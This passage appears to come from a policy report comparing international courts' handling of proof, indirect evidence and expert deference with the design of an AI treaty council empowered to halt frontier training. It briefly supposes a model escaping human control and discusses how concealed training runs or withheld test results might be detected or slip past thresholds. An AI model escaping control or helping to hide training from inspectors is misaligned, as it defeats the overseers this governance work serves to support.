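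Two of the three judges who disagreed with the majority about pollution did not think Argentina had proved its case either. Al-Khasawneh and Simma (2010), in *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, wrote that the Court had handled the science so badly that they could not assess either side's evidence. In their view, judges need expert help to decide which computer model best represents a river's flow, or how phosphorus binds to sediment, yet the majority had required Argentina to prove claims that the Court itself could not fully understand.

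Both governments had presented scientists as members of their legal teams, so the scientists didn't face cross-examination as witnesses would. The dissenters thought the Court could have told the parties to call their scientists as experts, or appointed its own. It had appointed its own in 1948, when it asked three naval specialists what Albania could have seen from its coast. In a separate declaration in *Pulp Mills*, Yusuf (2010) also found no practical obstacle to using experts on the River Uruguay.

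The dissenters, Al-Khasawneh and Simma, also argued that the Court should assess a project's risks before anyone built it. They based this on Article 12 of the 1975 treaty, which let the two governments bring a disagreement about a planned project to the Court. The majority held that the treaty did not forbid building while the judges considered a case, so Botnia could finish the mill before the judges looked for damage.

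Better experts might not have changed the result, at least on phosphorus, where the mill's share was tiny. They could have helped more with substances that build up over decades, since two years of readings provide little evidence about those. The criticism of the Court's method is still persuasive, because a court that cannot follow the evidence can rule that a party has not met its burden of proof without revealing that the real reason was its own failure to understand.

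The wording of the result could also mislead the public. The judges declared that Uruguay "has not breached" its duties, although in several places they had found only that Argentina had not proved a breach. The legal effect is the same, but a newspaper reader would probably conclude that the river was clean. A council that does not find a dangerous capability should announce that the capability was not proved, and avoid calling the model safe.

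An AI council also couldn't copy the Court's timetable. Pollution from a mill builds up slowly enough for monitors to notice it, and a government can close a mill that does too much harm. If the feared harm is that a model escapes human control, two years of operating data may come too late.

### Proving a risk instead

In the same judgment, the Court held that international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. A neighbouring state does not have to prove actual harm to show that a government skipped the assessment. The International Court of Justice's *Certaines activités et construction d'une route* (2015), which decided two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, extended this duty beyond industry and set out when it applies.

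1. Before starting an activity that could harm a neighbour's environment, a state must check whether there is a risk of significant cross-border harm.
2. If there is, the state must carry out a full assessment before work begins.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour where that is necessary to find ways of reducing it.

Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River, which runs along their border, without a proper assessment. It mainly alleged that the dredging could take water from the Colorado River, a branch that carries about 90% of the San Juan's flow. A Nicaraguan study from 2006 had predicted no significant effect, and experts for both governments later agreed. The judges found no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to do a full assessment or to consult.

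Nicaragua complained about a road that Costa Rica had begun building in December 2010. The road was almost 160 km long and followed the river for 108 km. Half of that stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, and some of it within five metres. Builders were cutting much of the road into slopes, and almost a quarter of it ran through former forest. Storms could wash soil into the river, and there were protected wetlands on both sides of the border. The International Court of Justice concluded from these facts that the road had carried a risk of significant harm. The judges needed maps and a construction plan to reach that conclusion, but not proof that harm had occurred.

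Costa Rica's lawyers said that officials had made a preliminary check and found no serious risk, but they produced no evidence of the check. Costa Rica commissioned several studies between 2012 and 2015, but these examined damage from stretches of road already built, so they did not meet its duty to assess the risk before construction.

Costa Rica also claimed that an emergency on the border had excused it from the assessment. The judges replied that an exemption in Costa Rican law could not remove an international duty, and that no emergency had justified skipping the assessment. The project would take years, and the government had declared the emergency only after work began. A government that wanted to skip safety tests because it was racing a rival would probably make a similar argument, so an AI treaty should specify which emergencies, if any, excuse a developer.

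Nicaragua won on the question of risk, but it failed to prove that the road had damaged the river. The experts' estimates implied that the road accounted for at most about 2% of the river's sediment, and the Court found that Costa Rica had broken no substantive environmental duty (International Court of Justice, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, 2015).

The duty has two weaknesses that an AI treaty would need to correct. Each state decides what its own assessment must contain, so a government could approve a superficial one. The penalty is also light, since Costa Rica, like Uruguay, received only a declaration that it had acted unlawfully. A treaty could define the tests in advance and forbid the next stage of training until the developer completes them.

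### How probability and severity combine

The duty to assess does not specify how large a risk must be. Two recent advisory opinions on climate change give the fullest answer, although neither binds any state.

In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered how governments must protect the oceans from greenhouse gases. ITLOS (2024) described the duty as one of due diligence, meaning that a state must make its best efforts but need not guarantee success. The effort required grows with the risk, which the tribunal defined by the severity of the harm and its probability or foreseeability. Because greenhouse gases rate highly on both measures, it called for "stringent" diligence.

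The International Court of Justice adopted this definition in July 2025. Its opinion, reprinted in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), calls for an assessment of "the risk and level of harm combined". Neither court gave a formula for combining them. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths would treat an 80% chance of 1,000 deaths the same as a 1% chance of 80,000, since both come to 800 expected deaths. Many people would worry more about the second, particularly if the deaths could start a wider collapse.

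Under this approach, a more serious harm justifies action at a lower probability, which is the reverse of the Court's rule for genocide charges. But if the possible harm is human extinction, almost any probability looks large enough. The judges did set a low minimum. Quoting an earlier opinion from the law of the sea tribunal, they held that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

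The two courts also used precaution in a way that is compatible with *Pulp Mills*. In that case, Argentina wanted the Court to use precaution to decide who must prove harm, and the Court refused. In the climate opinions, precaution helps to determine what a careful government must do when the science is incomplete. A complaining state would still bear the burden of proof, but could meet it by showing that another government knew of a plausible danger and ignored it. Under the United Nations text, governments must also actively look for the scientific information they need, so a government with the means to investigate couldn't use its own ignorance as a defense.

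*On the science coloured glasses of the ICJ*, a commentary from Völkerrechtsblog, praises the 2025 opinion for engaging with science that the *Pulp Mills* majority had tried to avoid. The comparison is slightly generous to the later Court, because governments broadly accepted the climate science, which a UN panel had already summarised, and the judges did not have to decide whether a particular state had caused particular damage. The Court acknowledged that tracing one state's emissions to another state's losses would be hard. An AI council would have to judge a named company's model, usually without a scientific consensus to rely on.

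### What a trigger could require

A treaty could make a halt depend on proof of future harm, of a present risk, or of a present capability that is used as a proxy for both.

| The council must find that | Useful evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Further training will cause serious harm | Forecasts of the model's abilities and of how people would use it | Nobody can be certain of a chain of events that has never happened |
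| Further training carries a serious risk of harm | Test results, progress between versions, the size of the next stage, the quality of safeguards | Experts may disagree widely about the probability |
| The model already has a specified ability | Tests that other teams can repeat | The ability may be a poor guide to the danger |

Future harm would be nearly impossible to prove, because the council would have to predict what the model will learn, whether someone will misuse it or lose control of it, and whether anyone will stop the damage in time. Suppose the council is confident that a training run has a one-in-fifty chance of producing a model that nobody can control. The council could act under a rule about risk if the treaty treats one in fifty as too high, but it could not act under a rule that requires proof of harm, because it thinks the disaster is 98% likely not to happen.

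Risk is still a forecast, but the council can establish some of the facts behind it, as the judges did when they assessed the road. It could find that the last model nearly reached the danger point, that the next stage uses five times as much computing power, and that the developer's security is weak. Whether those facts amount to "serious risk" would still be a judgement, and rival governments could easily disagree about it.

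A present capability is the easiest of the three to prove, because inspectors can run the test again. The controls at Trail worked the same way. But negotiators would still have to make a forecast when choosing which ability to test and what score should trigger the treaty. The Trail arbitrators had years of damage to learn from, and nobody has a comparable record linking test scores to AI catastrophes. The Trail award also let scientists revise the controls later, an option a capability treaty would need much more often.

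The trigger score would have to be below the level considered dangerous, because the model would keep improving as training continued. Suppose specialists think that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and that each stage of training adds about 10 points. A trigger at 60% would then leave about two stages before the model became dangerous. But if a new method added 25 points in one stage, a model could score 59%, just under the trigger, and reach 84% before its next test. The treaty could reduce that risk by requiring tests during each stage as well as between stages.

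Proof of a present capability is the most practical requirement for a long halt, because rival governments can check it. The treaty could also require developers to assess the risk before each large stage of training, which would catch some dangers that the capability test misses. If a developer began a stage without that assessment, the council could stop the run by showing that none existed.

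## Can a hidden fact be proved from indirect signs?

International courts accept indirect signs as proof of a hidden fact when the signs fit together and leave little room for an innocent explanation. An AI council would depend on this method if a developer kept its test results secret or a government concealed a training run, because inspectors can't test a model they don't know exists.

### Who knew about the mines?

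On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The explosions killed 44 people and injured 42. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), Britain argued before the ICJ that Albania had laid the mines, conspired with whoever did, or at least known they were there.

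Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid the mines itself. To show that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia to lay them, it relied on Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, who testified that he had seen two Yugoslav ships taking on mines at the port of Šibenik shortly before the explosions. The Court sent naval experts to Šibenik, but it treated what Kovacic had heard from others as mere allegation. It held that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty, so it made no finding about who had laid the mines.

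Albania's knowledge was easier to prove. The Court held that a state's control of its waters does not by itself show that the state knows what happens there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control keeps other states from gathering direct evidence, they may rely more freely on indirect evidence. The judges gave special weight to "a series of facts linked together and leading logically to a single conclusion", provided that the conclusion left no room for reasonable doubt. They relied on these facts:

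- Someone had laid the minefield recently, as Albania's own lawyers accepted by the end of the hearings.
- Albania kept a close watch on the channel that year. Its coastal guns had fired towards two British cruisers in May.
- After the mines came to light, Albania protested about the British minesweeping but not about the minelaying, and it opened no investigation.
- The Court's experts visited the Albanian coast and concluded that lookouts there would have seen the minelayers in normal weather.

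The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, even though Britain had not proved who laid the mines. Because Albania knew about the mines, it had a duty to warn approaching ships, and it had not done so.

The experts' conclusion assumed that Albania had posted lookouts and that they were awake, so on its own it left open the possibility that a poor country had failed to notice ships at night. Albania's statements about how carefully it guarded the coast made that less likely, and its odd reaction afterwards made it even less likely. Each fact therefore addressed a doubt that the others left open, which is more useful than having four facts that all vaguely support the same conclusion.

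A contemporary journal note, *Corfu Channel Case*, suggested that accepting different types of evidence for different charges "had the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". This view has some merit, because once Britain had shown how visible the minelaying would have been, Albania was likely to lose unless it could explain how its lookouts had missed it.

The case was decided on a fact that Britain could prove, and an AI treaty could be designed to work the same way. Suppose inspectors find that someone used a guarded data centre for an illegal training run, but cannot tell whether it was a company, an army unit or a foreign customer. If the treaty requires governments to report any such run they know about, the council need only prove that the government knew. Guards at the gate and a special allocation of electricity could be good evidence.

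### A demand for $2.5 million

Bribery, like secret minelaying, is hard to prove because the people who know about it want to hide it. The claimant in *EDF (Services) Limited v. Romania* was a British company that ran duty-free shops at Romanian airports with state-owned partners. It alleged that officials close to the prime minister had demanded $2.5 million to extend its contracts, and that the government destroyed the business after the company refused to pay.

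The arbitrators accepted that a demand for a bribe would breach Romania's duty to treat the investor fairly. But in their 2009 award, which rejected all of EDF's claims, they held that such a serious accusation against people at the top of the government required "clear and convincing evidence", and that EDF's evidence fell far short. It consisted mainly of testimony about private conversations, which the officials denied. The arbitrators had refused to admit a late audio recording, partly because they had doubts about its authenticity.

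Because EDF said it had refused to pay, no bank transfer could confirm its account. A victim who refuses to pay a bribe may therefore have less evidence than one who pays. Requiring clear and convincing evidence is hardest on people who behaved well, unless they recorded the demand for a bribe at the time and in a form that a tribunal will accept.

### Four million dollars for consultants

Metal-Tech, an Israeli company, agreed with two Uzbek state companies to build a plant to process the metal molybdenum. After the venture collapsed, Metal-Tech sued Uzbekistan under an investment treaty. According to the award from ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, in *Metal-Tech Ltd. v. The Republic of Uzbekistan* (2013), the project was worth about $19.4 million and Metal-Tech's share of the capital was $500,000.

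At a hearing in January 2012, evidence from Metal-Tech's own side showed that it had paid consultants roughly $4 million, which was eight times its share of the capital and about a fifth of the project's value. The recipients included a government official and the prime minister's brother, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Metal-Tech Ltd. v. Republic of Uzbekistan*.

The tribunal ordered Metal-Tech to explain what the consultants had done and to supply documents, without waiting for Uzbekistan to prove that the money was a bribe. It also held another hearing in May. Metal-Tech said the consultants had lobbied for the project and helped it deal with officials, but it produced almost no reports, letters or other records of that work.

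The ICSID tribunal examined seven matters, including the size of the payments, the missing proof of services, sham contracts, the consultants' lack of qualifications, and their links to officials in charge of the investment. Sierra Club Canada's *Investor corruption, bilateral investment treaties and international arbitration* adds that some of the money went to accounts in Switzerland and the British Virgin Islands, and that the timing of the payments did not match the supposed services.

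Some of this could have been innocent, since a foreign company may need well-connected local advisers and good advice can be expensive. But advisers who had earned $4 million honestly would normally have left some trace of their work, and the tribunal had given Metal-Tech months to find it. The tribunal found corruption "with reasonable certainty". Because the treaty protected only investments that complied with Uzbek law, the tribunal had no jurisdiction over Metal-Tech's claims.

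The evidence in the two cases differed much more than the standards did. One tribunal had disputed memories of a conversation, while the Metal-Tech tribunal had evidence of payments that the company admitted making. "Reasonable certainty" may not be much easier to satisfy than "clear and convincing evidence", so the difference in standards may not explain why Metal-Tech lost. The Metal-Tech arbitrators also said they did not need to rely on the burden of proof, because the evidence of payment came from the company and they had asked for the rest themselves.

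Wolters Kluwer's *Proving Corruption in Arbitration* describes *Metal-Tech* as one of the few cases in which corruption decided the outcome. Most tribunals discuss such allegations and then dismiss them as unproven. In *Metal-Tech*, the country escaped the claim even though its own official had taken the money, and the arbitrators acknowledged that outcomes like this may give governments an unfair advantage. An AI treaty should therefore prevent a government from escaping its own duties by proving that its officials helped a developer cheat.

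### The award that cost $11 billion

In 2010 Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a small company registered in the British Virgin Islands, signed a 20-year contract with Nigeria to build a plant and process natural gas that Nigeria would supply. Nigeria never delivered the gas and P&ID never built the plant. P&ID began an arbitration in London, and in 2017 the tribunal awarded it $6.6 billion for lost profits, plus interest at 7% a year from 2013. By 2023 Nigeria owed about $11 billion.

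That October the High Court in London found that P&ID had obtained the award by fraud. The company had bribed the legal director of Nigeria's petroleum ministry around the time of the contract, and had kept paying her during the arbitration so that she would not reveal the bribery. It had relied on false evidence about how the contract came about. It had also obtained confidential legal documents that showed how Nigeria was preparing its defence. The court later set the award aside.

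Some warning signs were visible from the start. A company with few staff and no record of building gas plants had won a 20-year deal without open competition. But Nigeria's lawyers did not allege bribery in the arbitration, and the arbitrators decided the case as the parties presented it. Nigeria found the payments only later, through criminal investigations and bank records obtained with the help of American courts. The judge, Robin Knowles, questioned whether the tribunal had to be so passive when so much public money was at stake and one side was defending itself badly.

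An AI council could be misled in the same way if it considered only the arguments governments brought to it. A government might fail to raise suspicious test results because it was proud of the company, owned shares in it or lacked the experts to notice them. The council therefore needs the power to ask its own questions, as the Metal-Tech tribunal did.

### What arbitrators should do with a red flag

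Arbitrators now have written guidance on these warning signs, which lawyers call red flags. In 2008, Lord Woolf, a former head of the English judiciary, chaired an inquiry into the arms company BAE Systems. The Metal-Tech tribunal drew on the inquiry's list of red flags, which includes advisers with no industry experience, unusually high commissions, payments to a third country and close ties to the customer's government.

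In 2019 the Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss anti-corruption organisation, published a toolkit for arbitrators with the University of Basel. In 2024 the International Chamber of Commerce, a business body that runs one of the busiest arbitration services, published a report on red flags and other indicators of corruption. Both documents treat a red flag as a reason to look further. Under both, arbitrators should ask for an explanation, consider the signs together, and find corruption only if the evidence as a whole meets the standard of proof.

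A list of red flags helps inexperienced arbitrators notice what a fraud investigator would see at once. However, people may start counting flags as if each were separate evidence. A consultant with an offshore account, a large fee and a short contract raises three flags, but all three might have the same innocent cause, such as the consultant being a specialist who works abroad and charges a lot. Dishonest companies can also read the list and arrange their payments to avoid raising flags.

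### When the evidence is withheld

In *Metal-Tech*, the missing records counted against the company that should have had them. The ICJ has been much more hesitant to draw such an adverse inference. In the Corfu Channel case itself, it asked Britain for the secret orders given to its ships, and Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The Court held that it could not draw from the refusal any conclusion that differed from what the events showed.

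The Bosnian genocide case raised the problem more sharply. Serbia had given the UN's criminal tribunal the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, the body that directed its army, but blacked out passages on grounds of national security. Bosnia asked the ICJ to order Serbia to produce complete copies. The Court declined, pointing out that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, particularly from the criminal tribunal's records. Bosnia also suggested that the Court could draw its own conclusions from the redactions. The Court said it had "not failed to note" the suggestion, but drew no inference.

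Judge Awn Al-Khasawneh, who dissented, thought one could reasonably expect the missing passages to help show what the killers intended and what part Serbia played. Most of Bosnia's case failed on those two points. His criticism is persuasive, because the Court neither saw the evidence nor penalized Serbia for hiding it. The majority could still have declined to infer genocide from blacked-out minutes, since governments have real military secrets and a missing paragraph can't easily make judges "fully convinced" of anything. But the judges could have read the documents privately before deciding.

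The International Court of Justice gave non-cooperation more prominence in its November 2026 judgment on Myanmar, which has a separate heading for "Myanmar's non-co-operation" (paragraphs 128 to 131). Those paragraphs are part of the discussion of evidential weight and come well after the single paragraphs on the burden and standard of proof. This placement suggests that the Court treated non-cooperation as affecting the weight of the available evidence, not as a reason to make Myanmar prove its innocence.

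The Gambia's lawyers accused Myanmar of deliberately destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killing. They also argued that the UN estimate of 10,000 deaths was too low and that some experts put the number at more than twice that, according to The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026). The Court kept to the UN's minimum and did not accept the charge about preventing births. Myanmar's lack of cooperation may have made the Court readier to trust the evidence it had, but it did not make up for missing evidence.

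A state can also be at fault for destroying evidence even if nobody knows what the evidence would have shown. In 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence, as Burma Campaign UK's *International Court of Justice* notes in its chronology. The 2026 judgment deals with compliance with that order in a separate part. An AI treaty could likewise make it an offence to delete test logs, whatever they contained.

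Commercial arbitrators have more developed conditions for drawing an adverse inference. The lawyer Jeremy Sharpe proposed an often-cited set in 2006. The party asking for the inference must have produced all the supporting evidence it could get, including enough to make its claim credible. The other party must have access to the missing evidence and know, or have reason to know, that it should produce it. The inference must also be reasonable and fit both the known facts and what the missing evidence would probably contain. These conditions would have helped in *Canada – Aircraft*, where the trade panel could draw an inference but had little guidance on when to do so.

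### Signs of a concealed training run

A training run is a past or present event at a particular place, so the Corfu Channel method fits it fairly well. The table lists some likely signs, with the innocent explanations a council would have to exclude.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What could exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre draws heavy, steady power for weeks | It serves AI customers, runs scientific simulations or mines cryptocurrency | Customer records, chip logs or an inspection |
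| A company has bought many more chips than it declares | It resold them, keeps spares or has not finished its building | Sales papers and a count of serial numbers |
| An employee reports a secret run | The employee has a grudge, misunderstood the project or is passing on a forgery | Details that only an insider would know and that inspectors can check |
| A new model is far better than its declared training explains | The developer found a better method or trained on another model's answers | A repeat of part of the declared training |

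Power use is a useful sign only for large runs. At the speed in Scher and colleagues' example, about 390 Nvidia H100 chips could complete 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. With their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly half a megawatt, less than many ordinary factories use. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would need a hundred times as many chips and about 50 megawatts, which is much harder to hide. A council looking for smaller runs would have to rely more on chip records and informants.

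Heavy power use also doesn't show whether a site is training a model or serving customers. Customer demand usually rises and falls over the day, whereas a training run tends to use its chips at full power day and night. But some newer training methods have a model generate huge numbers of answers and learn from the good ones, which can look much like serving customers. Inspectors would probably need the site's own logs to tell the two apart.

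Signs are independent if one innocent cause would not produce them all. Electricity bills, heat in satellite images and the volume of cooling water all depend on how much power a site uses, so they count as one sign. Chip purchases are partly independent of these, because chips can be bought and left unused, but any large, legitimate data centre will both buy many chips and use a lot of power. An insider's account is independent if it is not based on the same satellite images. A finished model's abilities are also separate evidence, because testers can measure them without knowing anything about the building.

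Several signs together are stronger evidence if they are independent. For example, if each of three independent signs appeared at one in ten honest data centres, all three would appear together at only one honest site in a thousand. If the signs all resulted from high power use, they could appear together at one in ten. Even independent signs wouldn't be conclusive, because a search of 5,000 honest sites would still produce about five false alarms. They would be good enough for choosing which sites to inspect, but weak grounds for accusing a government.

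The council would also have to consider fabrication. A government that wanted to slow a rival could forge an internal memo or coach a false witness, and it might refuse to reveal its source, claiming to protect a spy. The ICJ set a good precedent when it sent its own experts to Šibenik to examine a witness's story. The council should not count secret intelligence towards a finding unless its own inspectors have confirmed some important part of it, though it could still use the intelligence to decide where to look.

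A government's refusal to let inspectors enter a suspected site adds some weight to the case against it. How much depends on what else the site might contain. Refusing to open a military base is weak evidence, because governments would refuse whatever was inside. The evidence is much stronger if the government refuses to open a commercial data centre even after inspectors offer to look only at the chips and their logs.

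### Signs of withheld test results

Withheld test results leave different traces. A developer's records might show that it ran 12 sets of tests and reported 11. Its computing logs might show two days of work on a cyberattack test for which it submitted no score. The developer might also have added expensive safeguards against biological misuse while reporting that its model had no worrying ability in biology.

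Each of these signs has a possible innocent explanation. Software crashes, and testers discard results when they find that the answers had leaked into the training data. A company may add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did in 2025. It may also have good reason not to email a result, since the transcript of a successful biology test could help someone make a weapon. But a crashed test should leave an error log, and a discarded result should come with a note written at the time. The council should ask for those records before it assumes anything, and offer to read dangerous transcripts on the developer's premises.

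If the developer has no records and no convincing explanation, its position resembles Metal-Tech's. But inspectors with access to the model should run the missing test themselves before they infer anything, because a fresh result is better evidence and may show that the developer had nothing to hide.

Adverse inference matters most when the developer also refuses that new test or has deleted the version it tested. There is no need to halt work on a deleted model, but its test results would still have been evidence about the model that replaced it. The council could reasonably infer that the missing results were unfavourable and require the developer to test the new model before training it further.

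## How far should judges defer to technical experts?

A treaty council that receives a technical panel's report on an AI model has to choose a standard of review. It could decide the scientific question afresh (de novo review) or ask only whether the panel used a sound method. A council of diplomats would probably judge the science badly. But if its review became a formality, the panel alone would in effect decide whether training stopped. Trade judges have looked for a standard between these two for almost three decades, mostly in disputes over beef and apple imports.

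### Hormones in beef

The WTO's food-safety treaty, the SPS Agreement, covers measures against contaminated food, pests and disease. It lets each government choose how much risk to accept, including none. But under Article 5.1 a government must base its measure on a risk assessment, and under Article 2.2 it may not maintain the measure "without sufficient scientific evidence". These conditions make it harder for a government to shield local farmers from competition by claiming to protect consumers.

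In the 1980s the European Communities banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada later challenged the ban at the WTO. The Europeans wanted the panel to defer to their scientific judgement. They cited a rule for disputes about dumping (exporting goods at unfairly low prices) that requires a panel to accept a government's unbiased findings of fact even if the panel would have reached different ones.

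In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body declined to extend that rule to food safety. It also thought panels "poorly suited" to redoing a government's scientific work. It called for an objective assessment of the facts, which it described as "neither de novo review as such, nor 'total deference'". This standard gives panels little guidance on how much deference to show between those extremes.

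The judges held that the results of a risk assessment must "reasonably support" the measure, but the government need not quantify the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum. Merely theoretical uncertainty doesn't count as a risk, since science can never prove that a substance is perfectly safe. A responsible government may also follow a minority of qualified and respected scientists, especially if the danger is life-threatening.

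The European ban still failed because the studies behind it showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but had not examined the residues left in meat from treated cattle. At a hearing, one scientist, Dr Lucier, estimated that 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating treated meat. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not studied the residues himself.

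In a footnote, the judges used Lucier's estimate to calculate that up to 371 people in the European Union might get cancer this way. They applied the rate of one in a million to the EU's whole population of 371 million, although Lucier's estimate covered only women. The mistake didn't affect the result, but it shows how easily capable lawyers can misuse a simple statistic.

A trigger finding could have the same weakness as the European studies if it relied on evidence that large language models in general can help hackers. To show that a particular model reaches the treaty's threshold, the panel would need results for that model, with the tools its users could give it.

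### Reviewing an assessment in four steps

After losing the case, the Europeans commissioned 17 studies but kept the ban, and the United States and Canada retaliated with extra duties on European goods. In 2003 the Europeans passed a new law that permanently banned meat from cattle treated with the hormone oestradiol-17β and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with five other hormones. They argued that they now complied with the ruling and that the retaliation should end. A panel consulted six scientists and found that the new assessment did not justify the permanent ban.

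The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in *US/Canada – Continued Suspension* (2008). It held that a panel should not decide whether a risk assessment is correct, only whether it has the support of "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". The panel should proceed as follows:

1. Identify the scientific basis for the measure.
2. Check that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source. It may be a minority view, but it must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate science.
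3. Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, so that the evidence supports the conclusions.
4. Check that the results "sufficiently warrant" the measure.

The panel should have started with the European assessment and asked its experts whether the cited evidence could support each conclusion. An expert can answer that question even while disagreeing with the conclusion. Instead, the panel admitted that it could not evaluate the scientific data, so it surveyed its experts and followed either the majority or whichever opinion seemed best argued. The WTO Appellate Body added that a panel must not use its experts to find out whether they would have done the assessment differently.

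The dispute was largely about whether oestradiol damages DNA, because the Europeans reasoned that no dose of a substance that does could be called safe. The Americans held that a safe dose exists. One expert, Dr Cogliano, testified that both views were assumptions that nobody had demonstrated. Another, Dr Guttenplan, thought the evidence that harm would occur was weak but that the potential for harm "seems reasonable". Both experts' answers helped the Europeans under the four-step test, and the panel never explained why those answers did not change its conclusion.

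But Guttenplan and two other experts had also agreed that the meat posed no appreciable risk of cancer. The Appellate Body held that whether the risk was appreciable was not a question for the panel or its experts. Critics could fairly object that the test required judges to ignore the most useful thing the scientists had said. The best reply is that the Europeans had chosen to accept no avoidable risk, and a trade panel has no mandate to overrule that choice. An AI council would differ because its members would have to agree on one level of risk for everyone.

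The Appellate Body also found that the panel had treated the Europeans unfairly by relying on two experts who had worked on the international assessments the Europeans were contesting. An AI council would have trouble avoiding this problem, since few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked for a developer or a safety institute. It should at least bar anyone who designed or ran the disputed tests from advising on them.

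The judges reversed the panel but found the facts too contested to settle themselves. Ten years after the first appeal, nobody had ruled on whether the new ban was lawful. The Americans and Europeans settled the following year with a deal on imports of hormone-free beef. An AI council that found a flaw in a panel's report could not leave the question open, so it should return the report with specific questions and a short deadline.

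### Two disputes about apples

The judges in *Japan – Apples* (2003) examined similar points, although the case came before the four-step test. Japan feared fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. From 1994 it required regular tests and a 500-metre buffer zone around American orchards that exported to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Taken to Task on Apple Restrictions*.

A shipment could spread the disease only if an infected apple left the orchard, the bacteria survived the journey, and something carried them to a tree in Japan. According to USTR's *Appellee's Submission of the United States* (2003), the panel found too little evidence that mature apples would carry the infection or that the bacteria would reach a tree. It considered the risk negligible and the restrictions clearly disproportionate to it, and the Appellate Body agreed that Japan had breached Article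 2.2.

Japan's risk assessment failed as well. It had not evaluated apples separately from other ways the disease could spread, and considered only the restrictions already in place. The Appellate Body warned that an assessment must not be "distorted by preconceived views" about the measure to be taken. A panel would be making the same mistake if it knew its council wanted a halt and tested only whether a halt would work.

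Japan's fallback argument relied on Article 5.7, which lets a government act provisionally when there is too little evidence for a proper assessment, provided it uses the available information, seeks more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The argument failed because scientists had already studied fire blight thoroughly. Evidence about a new AI ability would often be limited enough to qualify, so a similar clause, particularly its duty to seek more evidence, would suit an AI treaty.

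Australia had kept out New Zealand's apples for about ninety years. According to the advocacy group Third World Network, New Zealand asked for access in 1999, and an Australian agency published a risk analysis in November 2006 that covered fire blight, a tree canker, a small midge and eight other pests. The agency estimated the probability of each step by which a pest could arrive and spread, often relying on expert judgement. Australia would admit the apples only under strict conditions, which New Zealand challenged.

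Some of the arithmetic exaggerated the danger, and a reviewer could notice this without expertise in plant disease. For an event it called "negligible", the agency used a range from zero to one in a million and treated every value as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two million. If 100 million apples arrived in a year, an event that was supposed to almost never happen would happen about 50 times.

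In *Australia – Apples* (2010), Australia argued that its experts' judgements on the intermediate steps should stand if they fell within the range of respectable scientific opinion. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that respectable opinion was enough for the underlying science but that the agency also had to explain how it drew its own conclusions from that science. According to New Zealand's statement, as recorded by the University of Reading (2010), all 16 challenged measures breached the rules. In *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*, Lewis (2011) credits the ruling with clarifying how panels should balance deference and thoroughness.

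The same ruling limited deference in another way. A country challenging a measure can argue that a milder one would protect just as well, and a panel must then judge the alternative for itself. Third World Network reports that Australia objected to this difference. The distinction would be useful to an AI council. The council should be slow to contradict its own panel about what a model can do, but it could decide for itself whether closer monitoring would control the danger as well as a halt.

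### Mexico's maize

In February 2023 a Mexican presidential decree banned genetically engineered maize in dough and tortillas. It also told agencies to phase the maize out of animal feed and other food, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Mexico said it was protecting health, native maize varieties and the communities that grow them. The United States, which sells Mexico billions of dollars' worth of maize a year, brought a case under the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), whose food-safety chapter borrows much of the WTO's wording.

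In December 2024, the USMCA panel in *Mexico — Measures Concerning Genetically Engineered Corn* (2024) ruled for the United States on all seven claims. It found that Mexico had based its measures neither on international standards nor on a risk assessment suited to the circumstances. According to Export Compliance Daily's *USMCA Dispute Panel Rules Against Mexico's GMO Corn Decree* (2024), Mexico had not documented any assessment of its own.

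Mexico therefore had little that a panel could defer to. A government can get considerable latitude under these rules, but only after it has done the work and documented it. Mexico later withdrew the measures, which USTR welcomed in *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

The WTO can no longer develop this case law in the usual way. Its Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. Panels still sit, but a government that loses can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Some governments have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves.

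The loss matters here because appeals produced the test. The panels in both hormone cases had misapplied the law, and without an appeal their mistakes would have stood. Other tribunals now handle similar disputes. When the EU challenged Britain's ban on fishing for sandeels, small fish that many seabirds eat, it submitted the 2008 hormones report to the arbitrators. They unanimously rejected the claim that the ban was not based on the best available scientific advice (Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025)), but they found that Britain had not properly considered proportionality for English waters. Each new tribunal can read the old test slightly differently, and no court can reconcile their readings.

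### How many whales does research need?

The International Court of Justice reviewed a government's science in a whaling case. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and a later moratorium on commercial whaling doesn't apply to whaling under these permits. Japan issued such permits from 2005 for JARPA II, a research programme in the Southern Ocean. Australia sued, arguing that the programme was commercial whaling presented as research.

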